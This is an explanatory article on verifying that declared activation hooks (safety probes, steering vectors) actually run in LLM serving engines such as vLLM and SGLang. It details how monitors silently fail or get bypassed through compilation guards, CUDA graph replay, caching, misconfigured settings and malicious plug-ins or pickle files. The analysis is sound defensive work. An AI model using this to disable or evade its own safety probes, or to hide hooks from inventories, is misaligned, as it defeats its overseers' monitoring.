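# Runtime integrity of inference-time hooks: checking that the activation hooks a deployer installed are the ones that run

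## What hooks on internal layers are and what deployers use them for

A hook is code that a programmer attaches to a point in an existing program and that runs whenever execution reaches that point. Programmers can attach hooks to the internal layers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents. These hooks read or change the numbers a layer produces while the model is answering. Companies use them to catch dangerous requests and to adjust a model's behaviour without retraining it.

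Runtime integrity means that when a request goes through the model, the hooks the company installed take effect, with none missing, added or altered. Checking that the model is genuine doesn't establish this, because hooks are part of neither the weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model) nor the prompt. An auditor could compare every weight with the original and read every prompt, and still not know whether the code meant to screen for cyberattacks ran.

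### From tokens to next-token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. In Beam, a model from Reflection AI, each vector has 5,120 numbers, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). In the standard design, summarised in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has a self-attention part, which lets a token's vector take in information from the tokens before it, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own.

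Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update, and the network adds the update to what was already there. Writing $h_\ell$ for a token's vector after block $\ell$:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The running vector is called the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes it as a sum to which every attention and MLP part adds its output. After the last block, a normalisation step and one matrix multiplication turn the newest token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each run of the layers over the input is called a forward pass, and the numbers the layers produce are called activations. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes, so a hook meant to cover the whole answer has to run about 500 times.

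Each block adds its output to the stream, so a vector added at block 14 is still in the sum at block 32 unless later blocks cancel it. Every block in between also computes its update from the changed sum. This is why a small edit in the middle of the network can change the final scores, and why the middle is a good place to look for signs of what the model is about to do.

### Where a hook attaches

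Developers write most of these models in PyTorch, a framework that represents a network as nested modules, with one for the whole model, one for each block, and one for the attention part of each block. Code in the same program can register a forward hook on any module. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls each time the module finishes, with the module's input and output as arguments. If the function returns a value, PyTorch passes that value on in place of the output; otherwise, the output normally passes on unchanged.

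A read hook copies or scores activations without changing them, while a write hook changes them. In PyTorch, the code for the two can differ by a single return statement, so a supplier's claim that a plug-in only monitors is worth checking.

The simplest write hook does activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations during inference (the stage at which a trained model answers requests) while the weights stay as they are. The hook adds a fixed vector to the residual stream:

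$$h' = h + a \cdot v$$

Here $h$ is the activation the block produced, $v$ is a direction that represents some behaviour, $a$ is a number that sets the strength, and $h'$ is what the next block receives. A negative $a$ steers the model away from the behaviour. A common way to find $v$ is to run the model on prompts with and without some instruction, say "answer in French", and take the difference between the activations.

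Read hooks mostly feed probes, small classifiers that score activations. The plainest probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and squeezes it into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this linear form at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Reflection AI's probe is more elaborate and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, but it has only about 350,000 trainable parameters, compared with roughly 500 billion in Beam.

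A probe's weights are meaningful only for the network whose activations it was trained on. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates* (June 2026) notes that text filters work on any model's prompts and outputs, while an activation monitor depends on the internal geometry of one checkpoint, or saved version of the weights. A deployer's description of a probe is therefore incomplete unless it names the exact model.

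A hook can also be attached to the right layer and still read the wrong quantity. Companies run models on inference engines, software that batches many users' requests together and optimises the arithmetic. Khatri found that in vLLM, a popular open-source engine, each block of a Llama-type model returns the MLP's output and the residual stream separately and leaves adding them for later. A naive hook that takes only the first of these runs every time, but its probe scores the MLP output alone. Khatri's library adds the two before passing anything to a probe, and raises an error if it receives a format it doesn't support. At every step, it also has to work out which rows of the engine's shared table belong to which user's request, because the rows move as requests come and go.

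A read hook can change a model's output even though it doesn't edit the activations. Yu and colleagues placed capture points, which only read activations, in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and compared its outputs with those of the untouched version. At most places the outputs matched bit for bit. Capture points on the attention query and key vectors (which determine how much tokens attend to one another) changed the output when the model ran in 16-bit arithmetic, because storing a value there kept the compiler from merging neighbouring steps. The difference vanished in 32-bit arithmetic. This effect makes it harder to detect write hooks by looking for changed outputs.

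### IBM's vLLM Hook

Until recently, most of this happened in research labs, and the fast engines that serve the public offered little access to a model's internals. IBM researchers ran into this limitation when a colleague, David Cox, asked whether their techniques worked on vLLM. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) describes version 1 of the open-source plug-in that resulted.

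A configuration file specifies where the plug-in hooks. The published example is for an eight-billion-parameter IBM Granite model. It lists 41 attention heads (the parallel units inside each attention part) across layers 6 to 19 and selects only the last token's query values. For steering, the file gives the method, the coefficient $a$, the layers and the path to a file that holds $v$. IBM calls capturing internal states while the model generates as usual "passive programming" and altering them "active programming"; these correspond to read hooks and write hooks. Inside the engine, components that IBM calls workers capture or steer the states, and separate analyzers compute scores from what the workers saved. By default, the workers build their operations into the engine's compiled graph, since ordinary PyTorch hooks do not run there.

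The file does not fully determine what the hooks do, because the code is in the plug-in, the steering vector is in another file, and an individual request can override the steering settings. Even a read hook that captures everything correctly provides no protection if the application never calls the analyzer.

The uses that Ko and colleagues list show what deployers stand to lose. One use is detecting prompt injection, an attack that places orders to the model inside a document or web page. The plug-in measures how strongly the selected heads attend to the deployer's original instruction, and a low score suggests that the model is attending to something else. Two probes check for hallucinations, or invented facts. The first labels answers to scientific claims as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and the second uses the prompt's last token to estimate the risk of hallucination before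 the model produces any output. Another probe monitors agents, which are models that can use software tools. Before each action, it estimates the probability that the agent will follow an order injected through a tool's result. The steering demonstration improves instruction following. The plug-in also has more routine uses, such as ranking documents and picking out the database columns relevant to a question.

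Speed is a large part of the appeal of hooks. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), a set of slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports timings for the attention-based injection detector on the Granite model. Generation took 1.060 seconds without the hook and 1.072 seconds with it, an increase of about 1%. Using a second call to the same model as a judge brought the total to 1.153 seconds, about 9% more than plain generation. In a separate test on a small Microsoft model, generation on vLLM took about 2.7 seconds with or without steering, while steering with the standard Hugging Face research library took 25.1 seconds. The plug-in's developers ran these tests themselves, on version 0 and with one model for each task, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a busy server. The hook's speed advantage is believable, though, because it reuses numbers that the forward pass computes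 anyway.

### Probes in production

Large laboratories also say they use probes because they require little computation. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025 that linear probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation. By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had made a linear probe the first stage of a defence against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. In a shadow deployment, which runs on real traffic without acting on its verdicts, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic. It used about a fortieth of the computation of their earlier classifier, which read every exchange in full.

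Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google runs probes against cyber misuse in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. In their most accurate set-up, a probe decides the clear cases and a language model judges the rest, about 8% of the total. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. OpenAI uses probes as the bottom layer of the system that monitors its internal traffic for misaligned behaviour. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0", ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. Among smaller deployers, the Japanese internet company Rakuten scans tokens for personal data during inference so that private details do not reach outside providers, according to Latent Space, an AI newsletter and podcast.

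Reflection AI has published the most detailed operating figures. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, while a general-purpose language model reading the text caught 72.7%. On short, isolated requests, the text-reading models did better at low false-alarm rates. Users received tokens only after the probe had scored them. The server's output fell by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users and the probe on its own graphics processor. When the probe shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. These slowdowns give a deployer under pressure to cut costs some reason to switch the probe off or send answers without waiting for it.

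In a two-stage design, the second-stage classifier takes more compute and checks only what the probe passes on. If the probe's hook does not run and the software treats "no score" as "no risk", the classifier does not run either. Khatri's library makes the deployer choose in advance whether a request continues (fail-open) or stops (fail-closed) when a probe with a time limit exceeds it or crashes, but neither setting takes effect if the hook was never attached.

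There is less evidence that public products use write hooks. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has steered Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters, in real time on an inference server. This work and IBM's timings show that steering works at serving speed, but both are demonstrations, and the laboratories' statements cited above concern only read hooks.

### The parties, and an invented example

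The deployer offers the model to the public and decides which hooks should run. The plug-in supplier, such as IBM, writes the hook software, which may contain mistakes or malicious code. The operator, often a cloud company, controls the servers. The user sends requests and sees only the answers. The verifier wants evidence that the right hooks ran, and may be an auditor, a regulator, a business customer, or the deployer itself when it rents servers.

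Verifiers use two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A signed hash of a configuration file proves which file the deployer approved, but not whether the engine loaded it. If the file contains only a path to the steering vector, the signed hash doesn't verify the vector either.

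Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant on a model with 32 blocks, numbered 1 to 32. The bank has declared two hooks. The first, a steering hook, adds $a \cdot v$, with $a = 4$, to the output of block 14 to make the model keep to the bank's instructions. The second, a risk probe on the output of block 20, scores the last token of each prompt and stops the request if the score exceeds 0.9. The bank trained the probe with the steering on.

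Now suppose the steering hook silently fails to run. The probe still runs, but on activations that lack $4v$. If blocks 15 to 20 wrote the same updates as before, the sum inside the probe, $w \cdot h + b$, would fall by $4(w \cdot v)$. With $w \cdot v = 0.2$, the drop is 0.8, and a fraudulent request that used to score 0.93 now scores about 0.86 and goes through. (In reality, those blocks would compute different updates, so the shift could be larger, smaller or in the other direction.) The bank's monitoring page still shows a working probe at block 20 with the right weights and threshold.

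## When a hook counts as running: declared, registered and executed hooks

The bank with the failed steering hook intended to run two hooks, but only one was working. Distinguishing three sets of hooks helps describe that gap exactly. The declared hooks, $D$, are those the deployer intends to run. The registered hooks, $R$, are those listed in the running program's tables. The executed hooks, $E(x)$, are those that took effect while the model handled a particular request $x$.

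Every entry in $D$ must specify the hook's code, its parameters, its place and its position in the order. The place includes the layer number, which of the layer's quantities the hook reads or modifies, and at which tokens. The bank's steering hook acts on every token, so it should take effect in every forward pass, while its risk probe should take effect only in the pass that finishes reading the prompt.

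Hook integrity is then the condition

$$E(x) = D \quad \text{for every request } x \text{ in scope,}$$

where equality means the same hooks with the same code, parameters, places and order. The deployer sets the scope, and might leave out its engineers' test traffic, for example. Where a single request can override the steering strength, as in IBM's plug-in, $D$ has to be a rule that gives the right hooks for each request, since no fixed list would fit them all.

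The condition can fail in four ways:

- Omission: a declared hook does not take effect. Block 15 of the bank's model receives the unsteered vector.
- Addition: an undeclared hook takes effect. Some other component adds a vector of its own at block 9.
- Substitution: a hook runs in the declared place with different code or parameters. The steering strength is 2 where the bank declared 4, or the file that should hold $v$ holds another vector.
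- Misplacement: the right hook runs at the wrong layer, on the wrong quantity or token, or in the wrong order.

A crude comparison of two lists would show a substitution as one missing hook and one extra. It should have its own name because its usual causes are different, such as a stale settings file rather than a hook someone forgot to attach.

The condition does not include the registered set $R$. The hook tables are easy to inspect, and comparing them with the declaration catches some failures. But even without an attacker, either $R$ or the executed set $E(x)$ can contain a hook that the other lacks.

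### Order, and what integrity leaves out

The order of hooks matters when they act on the same values. Take an activation with two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$. Hook A sets the first number to zero, and hook B adds $(3, 0)$.

$$\text{A then B:}\quad (2,1) \to (0,1) \to (3,1)$$

$$\text{B then A:}\quad (2,1) \to (5,1) \to (0,1)$$

The same two hooks at the same layer leave the first number at 3 or 0, depending on their order. Two hooks that only add vectors give the same sum in either order, apart from rounding, so a declaration doesn't need to specify it. The order does matter for a probe and a steering hook on the same block, because it determines whether the probe scores the steered or the unsteered vector.

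Integrity in this sense is quite narrow. A model can have genuine weights and give a correct answer without it. If the bank's probe is missing, for example, every harmless request still gets the reply it would have got with the probe in place. A changed answer does not disprove integrity either, since even the read-only capture points that Yu and colleagues tested could alter a model's output.

Integrity also doesn't depend on how well a hook works. If the bank trained its probe on poor examples and the probe misses most fraud, $E(x) = D$ still holds.

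### How PyTorch runs a hook

PyTorch keeps a table of hooks on every module, plus global tables that apply to all modules at once. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, gives the sequence. When a program calls a module, a method named `__call__` does the following:

1. It combines the global hooks with the module's own.
2. It runs the pre-forward hooks, which may replace the inputs.
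3. It runs `forward`, the function that contains the layer's actual arithmetic.
4. It runs the forward hooks, which may replace the output.

Hooks therefore run only when the module is invoked through `__call__`. A program that calls `forward` directly runs the module's computation without its hooks, as a reply in the forum thread *Any different between model(input) and model.forward(input)* warns, but the table still lists all of them. One such call in an optimised model file is enough to cause an omission that cannot be detected from $R$.

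Global hooks can make the order of execution differ from the order of registration. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a global forward hook runs before the module's own hooks. Suppose the bank attaches hook A to block 14, and another component later registers hook B globally, with a condition that restricts it to block 14. B runs before A, and the first number ends up at 0 instead of 3.

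In this style of execution, called eager mode, Python runs the model's code line by line and launches each operation on the graphics processor (GPU) as it reaches it. The PyTorch hooks in the tables are the ones that run, as long as the program calls every layer in the ordinary way. Production engines avoid eager mode because it is slow. They instead use two optimisations, each of which can make $E(x)$ differ from $R$.

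### Tracing and guards

The first is torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler. When a program first calls the model, the compiler follows, or traces, the Python code and turns it into a compiled graph, a fixed and optimised version of the forward pass. Later calls run the graph instead of the Python.

According to *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023; last updated January 2026), early versions of the compiler ignored hooks. The current compiler traces `__call__`, finds the hooks there and builds their operations into the graph. For this to work, according to Constable, the user must install the hooks before compiling and not change them afterwards.

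The compiler can detect when a graph is out of date by using guards, quick checks that run before each use of the graph. Jain (2025), in *Inside torch.compile Guards*, gives the example of a small model whose code adds two numbers, 2 and 5, stored in an object called `pair`. The compiler writes 2 and 5 into the graph as constants, with guards to check that `pair` still holds them. Another guard checks that the input still has 4 rows and 8 columns. When an input with 8 rows arrives, that guard fails and PyTorch compiles again. A function can build up a list of graphs this way, and each call runs the first graph whose guards all pass.

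By default, the setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` leaves out guards on modules' hook tables, which are Python dicts. This saves time on every call, but the drawback, in Constable's words, is "not noticing if any hook dict is changed" later. In Jain's sample listing, the guards on the global hook tables check only each table's type, which stays the same when a hook is added.

PyTorch's developers gave their reasons in the message accompanying the change, *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default*. Most users have no hooks, so most would be running checks they don't need. The simplest use, registering a hook before compiling and never removing it, works without extra settings. The developers had also considered leaving hooks out of the trace unless a user asked for them, but that would have meant testing two versions of the tracing code. They admitted that their choice "leaves silent correctness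 issues if users modify/remove their hooks later".

This is a reasonable trade-off for a research framework, but an awkward one for a safeguard. Under the change as the message describes it, users got a warning when they registered a hook before compiling, which works, but no warning when they registered one afterwards, which fails. The developers had no way yet to detect the second case.

If the bank registers its steering hook after compiling, the table lists the hook but the graph omits it. It is perhaps more worrying if an operator removes a suspicious hook after compiling, because the table no longer lists the hook while the graph still applies it to every request.

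Recompilation can make a hook run on some requests but not others. Suppose the bank registers its probe too late, and the next request has a new shape. The shape guard fails, PyTorch traces the code again, and the new graph includes the probe. A request with the old shape can still get the old graph, without the probe. After eight recompilations, the default limit, PyTorch stops compiling that function. It still uses the existing graphs for calls that match them, and runs other calls eagerly, with their hooks. Whether the probe runs could then depend on the length of the customer's message, so testing one prompt would not show whether the probe runs for other shapes.

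A deployer can switch the guards on hook tables back on, but this slows the program, and commercial pressure favors fewer checks. In a test model with many nested modules, Jain measured about 0.9 milliseconds of guard checks per call and described optional settings that cut this almost to zero by dropping most of the checks. PyTorch labels those settings "unsafe" because the program might keep using an outdated graph and give wrong results without an error.

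According to vLLM's *torch.compile integration*, the vLLM engine finishes all compilation before it serves any requests, and no request triggers a new compilation. *Guard-Free Dynamic Shapes* (Sakka, Hirsh and colleagues, 2025), written by PyTorch developers, says that vLLM "unsoundly drops all guards". vLLM's current documentation still describes dropping guards as a risk of its default mode and offers stricter modes. Under vLLM, then, switching the hook guards back on probably has no effect, and no later recompilation will pick up a hook registered after startup.

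Some mistakes are easy to notice because they raise an error. vLLM needs the whole forward pass in one graph, so the compiler fails when it reaches Python code it cannot trace. For example, a hook that saves a file should stop the server from starting if the plug-in registers it early enough.

vLLM also stores its compiled graphs on disk, reuses them after a restart, and lets operators copy them to other machines. It decides whether a stored graph still applies from the engine's settings, PyTorch's settings and the source code it traced. vLLM's debugging guide concedes that this cache is "unfortunately not always correct", usually because the engine left some factor out of the comparison. A steering strength in a plug-in's own settings file looks like the sort of factor that could go missing. If the compiler had written a strength of 4 into the graph, a server that restarted with a strength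 of 2 might load the old graph and steer at 4. This is an inference from how the cache works and not a reported incident, but it would be a substitution that survives a restart.

### CUDA graph replay

The second optimisation reduces the time spent launching kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. The CPU normally launches them one at a time. A CUDA graph, a feature of NVIDIA's GPU software, records a sequence of launches once and then replays the whole sequence on a single instruction from the CPU. NVIDIA's *PyTorch CUDA Graph Integration* reports that the speedup is often 1.2 to 3 times. vLLM replays CUDA graphs by default, as does SGLang, another open-source engine.

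An ordinary hook consists of Python instructions, which run on the CPU, and the GPU kernels they launch. The recording contains only the kernels, so replay repeats whatever the hook does on the GPU and skips whatever it does in Python.

A steering hook runs a kernel that adds $a \cdot v$. If the hook was in place when the CUDA graph was recorded, every replay performs the addition, even after someone deletes the hook from the table. The recording may also fix the hook's strength, $a$. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors* demonstrates this with a function that raises 2 to a power. After being recorded with the exponent 3, the function still returns 8 when the program asks for exponents 4 and 5, where the right answers are 16 and 32. Similarly, a bank that lowered $a$ from 4 to 2 by changing a Python number would keep steering at 4. Storing the strength in GPU memory and overwriting it there avoids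 this, because a CUDA graph fixes the memory addresses it reads but not the values stored at them.

Replay also always takes the branch that Python took during the recording. If a hook steers only when a Python flag is on, it will steer on every replay or on none, depending on whether the flag was on when the engine made the recording at startup.

CUDA graph replay can also make monitoring code give wrong results. In one NVIDIA example, a Python counter stays at 4 because replay doesn't run the line that increments it. In another, a program saves three results that should be 1, 2 and 5, but all three read 5 because each replay overwrites the same memory. A monitor that saved its scores this way and averaged them would return only the latest score. Some failures are visible, though. PyTorch's *CUDAGraph Trees* (2023) notes that moving a number from the GPU to the CPU during recording raises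 an error.

A hook registered after a model is recorded for replay usually does nothing. NVIDIA shows this with a container that holds three layers, making four modules in total. The program records the container with a PyTorch helper function, registers a hook on each module and runs the model once. It prints "Registered: 4, Called: 1". Only the container's hook ran, because replay never calls the layers inside. The hooks cannot be registered earlier, because the helper does not allow hooks before recording. NVIDIA describes this as a fundamental limitation of the helper.

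For this reason, ordinary PyTorch hooks in IBM's vLLM Hook run only in eager mode, and the plug-in by default builds its operations into the graph instead. Ko and colleagues describe how it reserves a fixed area of GPU memory for each layer to capture activations. Copying values into that area is a GPU operation, so replay repeats it. The plug-in also wraps the functions that prepare and execute each pass. Those functions run on the CPU every time, outside the recording, and their wrappers collect the captured values. PyTorch's tables need not list any of this, so $R$ can be empty while every declared hook runs.

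*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) sets `enforce_eager=True` in its sample code for vLLM. This turns off both the compiler and CUDA graphs, because the hooks would not run otherwise. If a deployer copied the code and later removed that setting for speed, the hooks would silently stop running.

The same sample shows how easily a hook can be misplaced. Its hook takes the last row of the first of the two parts that a Llama block returns. If Khatri's account of vLLM holds for the version in question, that first part is the MLP output alone, without the residual stream. The last row belongs to the last request in the batch, which is harmless when scanning one prompt at a time but wrong on a busy server. *VERS* (2026), which also steers inside vLLM, edits the sum of the two parts. In mixture-of-experts layers, where several specialised sub-networks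 share the MLP's work, it makes the edit after the engine has combined their outputs. The paper also audits whether the edits landed on the intended tokens.

Whether a hook runs on a customer's request can also depend on other customers' traffic. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* explains that the engine chooses how to run each batch from its shape. In the default mode, if every request in the batch is generating tokens, the engine replays a recording of the whole model. If it is still reading the prompts of some requests, it replays the model in pieces and runs attention eagerly in between. If no recording fits, it runs the batch without one. An operator can also switch the compiler off and leave CUDA graphs on. An ordinary Python hook would then run only for batches that fit no recording, so a customer's request might get the probe only because the server was unusually busy.

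The engine also does warm-up runs at startup, some of them without replay. A hook that writes to a log can run during these and record that it ran before the engine has handled any customer requests.

### A prefix served from the cache

So far, $E(x)$ has covered the forward passes made for request $x$, but caching complicates this. The attention part of each block computes keys and values for every token and uses them again when processing later tokens. Engines store these keys and values in the KV cache. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, as the bank's requests do if they all open with the same instructions, the engine reuses the stored keys and values and skips the forward pass for those tokens.

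If there is no forward pass, no hook runs. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) documents the effect in SGLang, whose cache stores keys and values but not hidden states, the vectors that flow from block to block. A program that needs hidden states for cached tokens receives too few of them, with no error. The paper's fix lets the caller name the first token whose hidden state it needs, and the engine then uses the cache only for earlier tokens. *Hidden states*, a documentation page for the separate caching tool LMCache, warns of "truncated or wrong activations" in the same situation and describes a store for hidden states that is off by default. Earlier methods of extracting hidden states from vLLM required disabling prefix caching entirely, along with other features.

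The bank's probe avoids the gap because it reads the prompt's last token, which the engine has to compute to score the next one. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt would have the gap.

Write hooks have a different problem, because their effects outlast the pass in which they ran. The project page *Improving Activation Steering* describes conversations in which the engine stores the keys and values of steered tokens and reuses them every turn, so a small steering effect accumulates and the text becomes less coherent. The bank can have the reverse problem if the engine processes its instructions while steering is off and caches the result. When the next request runs with steering on, the hook acts on every token the engine computes, but those tokens attend to the cached, unsteered keys and values. The bank never declared this mix of steered and unsteered states, which would also affect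 the probe at block 20, because the probe's input depends on everything the last token attended to.

A write hook should count as executed on a cached token if it ran, with the declared code and parameters, in the pass that produced the token's stored keys and values, even if that pass was part of an earlier request. A read hook should count if its result for that token is still available. This makes verification harder, because some of the relevant passes happened during other users' requests and the record of one request is not enough. But a definition limited to the request's own passes would approve an answer even if the write hook had never run on the cached tokens. An engine could avoid the problem by never sharing cached text between requests with different hook settings.

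### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large target model checks all the guesses in one forward pass. In vLLM, each request adds one token plus its guesses to that pass. With three guesses, that makes four rows of activations, so a hook written for one row per request would miss three of them or read the wrong one.

The target model's hooks are the ones that matter, because its scores determine which of the draft model's guesses are accepted. A steering hook on the draft model alone would change little beyond which tokens are proposed. The target model also produces activations for guesses it rejects when checking them, so a probe might flag text that no customer sees. A sensible declaration requires the hooks to cover every accepted token and specifies how to handle alarms about rejected ones. It should also count tokens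 rather than passes, because a 500-token answer no longer takes about 500 passes.

Hooks can miss generated tokens even without speculative decoding. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* describes a built-in way to save the target model's activations for training draft models and for offline analysis. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, written to promote a competing tool, points out that the documented version saves hidden states only for the prompt. That would be enough for the bank's probe, but for a probe declared on the answer it would be an omission at every token.

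### A hook on only some of the GPUs

Tensor parallelism can split a model that is too large for one GPU. Each GPU holds a share of every layer, and a separate process runs each share. Each process has its own copy of the model's modules, with its own hook tables, so there is no single $R$ to inspect. vLLM also keeps a separate directory of compiled graphs for each process, and PyTorch records CUDA graphs separately for each device.

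In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), the researchers used a read hook to capture attention queries and keys from a 35-billion-parameter model running on two GPUs. Each process saved only the values for its own share of the attention heads, and the researchers joined the two halves afterwards. If one process had lacked the hook, half of the heads would have been missing, and detecting the loss would have depended on the code that joins the files. IBM's injection detector, which relies on 41 chosen heads, could lose some of them in this way and still produce a score.

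A partial write hook is stranger. In the usual layout, every GPU holds a full copy of the residual stream, computes its share of the next update and adds its share to the others'. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ stand for the shares that two GPUs compute. If only the first GPU applies the steering, the next update is

$$f_1(h + a \cdot v) + f_2(h),$$

which is the update of neither the steered model nor the unsteered one. The two copies of the residual stream also disagree from then on. So $E(x) = D$ has to hold on every GPU that the declared place touches. For a hook on a few attention heads, those are the GPUs that hold the heads, and for a hook on the residual stream they are all of them.

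### A probe whose verdict nobody uses

Because IBM's analyzers are optional, a hook can capture activations perfectly while the application never computes a score, or computes one and ignores it.

If $D$ lists only the capture, integrity holds even though the deployer has no protection. The bank's entry for its risk probe also includes stopping the request, so the probe belongs to $E(x)$ only if the application compared the score with the threshold and acted on the outcome. The entry should also specify when the score must arrive, because the application can't block an answer the customer has already read.

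Write hooks don't need this clause because the altered activations go straight into the next block. For a read hook, the clause extends the declared system beyond the network into the application's ordinary code, which PyTorch's hook tables and CUDA graphs don't cover.

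## How an undeclared hook can enter a serving stack

An undeclared hook, like most of the failures described so far, can occur without an attacker. An engineer might try out a steering vector on a live server and forget to remove it. A simple check would probably find that hook, because nobody is hiding it. Someone who deliberately installs an undeclared hook may also be able to change what the checks report, and how much they can change depends on their access.

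The table below names checks that later sections examine in detail. A hook inventory lists the hooks found in a running system, for comparison with the declared ones. A coverage record logs which points in the forward pass the program reached and how often. An activation fingerprint is a short summary of activations, saved so that a verifier can compare it with its own. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine loaded.

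| Position | What they can add, remove or alter | Checks they could falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in supplier | The hook code, steering vectors and probe weights in the package, either from the start or through an update | The package's description, its own logs, and any declaration the deployer copies from it. If the package contains code, also everything in the third row |
| Someone who can edit deployment settings | Which hooks load, their layers, order, strength and file paths, and engine options that stop hooks from running | A declaration stored with the same settings, and the settings for logs and alerts. If a setting can name code to load, also everything in the third row |
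| Someone with code running in the serving process | Any hook at any time, and activations directly, without an entry in any hook table | Every check that runs in that process, including hook inventories, coverage records, logs and saved activation fingerprints |
| Administrator of the host | All of the above, plus the engine, its libraries, the drivers, and which program answers a request | Every check in ordinary software on the machine, even one that inspects the serving process from outside |
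| Someone with physical access | All of the above, plus the hardware | Possibly attestation too, if they can extract the hardware's signing key or tamper with memory |

The last two rows describe an ordinary server. Some processors can encrypt a program's memory so that the host's administrator cannot read or change it, which takes away much of the administrator's power.

A malicious supplier can also defeat integrity checks without falsifying anything. Suppose the bank downloads a malicious steering vector, computes the file's hash and writes the hash into its declaration. The declared hook then runs on every request, so $E(x) = D$ holds and no integrity check raises an alarm. These checks compare the running system with what the deployer approved, but don't test whether the deployer should have approved it.

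### Plug-ins and settings as ways in

In vLLM, installing a package can be enough to run its code inside the engine. Python packages can register functions for other programs to load, and vLLM looks for packages registered as its plug-ins. According to vLLM's *plugin system*, every process the engine creates loads these plug-ins before it starts any work. The source code published by vLLM shows that all of them load unless an environment variable restricts loading to a list of approved names. An operator could therefore unknowingly install a plug-in as a dependency of another package.

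Plug-ins can also replace parts of the engine. On its blog, vLLM (2025) recommends them as a way to override engine code without changing the original source files. An auditor who compared those files with the official release would find no difference.

An attacker who can edit the launch settings may not need to install a plug-in. vLLM loads Khatri's probing library through a single engine argument, which names a Python class to mix into each worker. The class wraps the function that executes each forward pass and attaches its hooks only when they are needed, so an inventory taken before then would miss them. Khatri uses this for legitimate monitoring, but the same argument would load a hostile class that was present on the machine.

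SGLang has a server argument that takes a list of hooks, each specified by a pattern for module names and the path to a function that builds the hook. If the pattern matches no module, the server prints a warning and starts without the hook, so one mistyped layer name can remove a safeguard. According to SGLang, operators can put the server's arguments in a configuration file, but command-line arguments override it. A deployer who hashes only the file could therefore approve one set of hooks and run another.

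Application code can also attach hooks after the engine has started. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* does this through vLLM's `apply_model` method. It first sets an environment variable that allows "insecure serialization", so a deployer could treat that variable as a warning sign.

Smaller edits can do as much damage. Someone could move a hook to the wrong layer by editing the configuration file that Ko and colleagues describe, without changing any code.

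### An audit of eight steering libraries

People share steering vectors on public sites much as they share models. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source libraries and formats for applying them: steering-vectors, repeng, pyreft, vLLM-Lens, EasySteer, llama.cpp's control vectors, rotalabs-steer and IBM's activation-steering. The audit did not cover vLLM Hook, a separate IBM project.

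The researchers looked at three stages. Distribution is how a plug-in reaches the user, the interface is what the plug-in can touch once loaded, and runtime is whether anything watches it while it works. Their table gives these counts:

| Stage | Feature | Libraries with it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Digital signatures | 0 of 8 |
| Distribution | Integrity check on the file | 0 of 8 |
| Distribution | Loading a file can run code | 4 of 8 |
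| Interface | Can read and write any layer | 8 of 8 |
| Interface | Limit on the size of a change | 0 of 8 |
| Interface | Access to the computer's files | 7 of 8 |
| Runtime | Identity verification | 0 of 8 |
| Runtime | Input and output filtering | 0 of 8 |
| Runtime | Perplexity check | 0 of 8 |

(Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A sudden rise can mean that steering has garbled the output.)

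Loading a steering vector can run code, even though the vector is supposed to be only a list of numbers. Several libraries store vectors with pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run when a program loads it. Someone who appears to supply only data can therefore run code in the serving process, which moves them from the first row of the table of positions to the third.

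The text and the table both give a total of four libraries but differ slightly on the reason. The text calls all four "pickle-based", but the table lists pickle for only three: steering-vectors, pyreft and vLLM-Lens. The fourth, EasySteer, is listed with GGUF and JSON, which normally contain only data. The table also says that loading rotalabs-steer's vectors runs no code, although they are stored in PyTorch's `.pt` files, which usually rely on pickle. PyTorch's restricted loading mode might explain this, but the paper doesn't say. Deployers who use EasySteer or rotalabs-steer should check how the library loads files.

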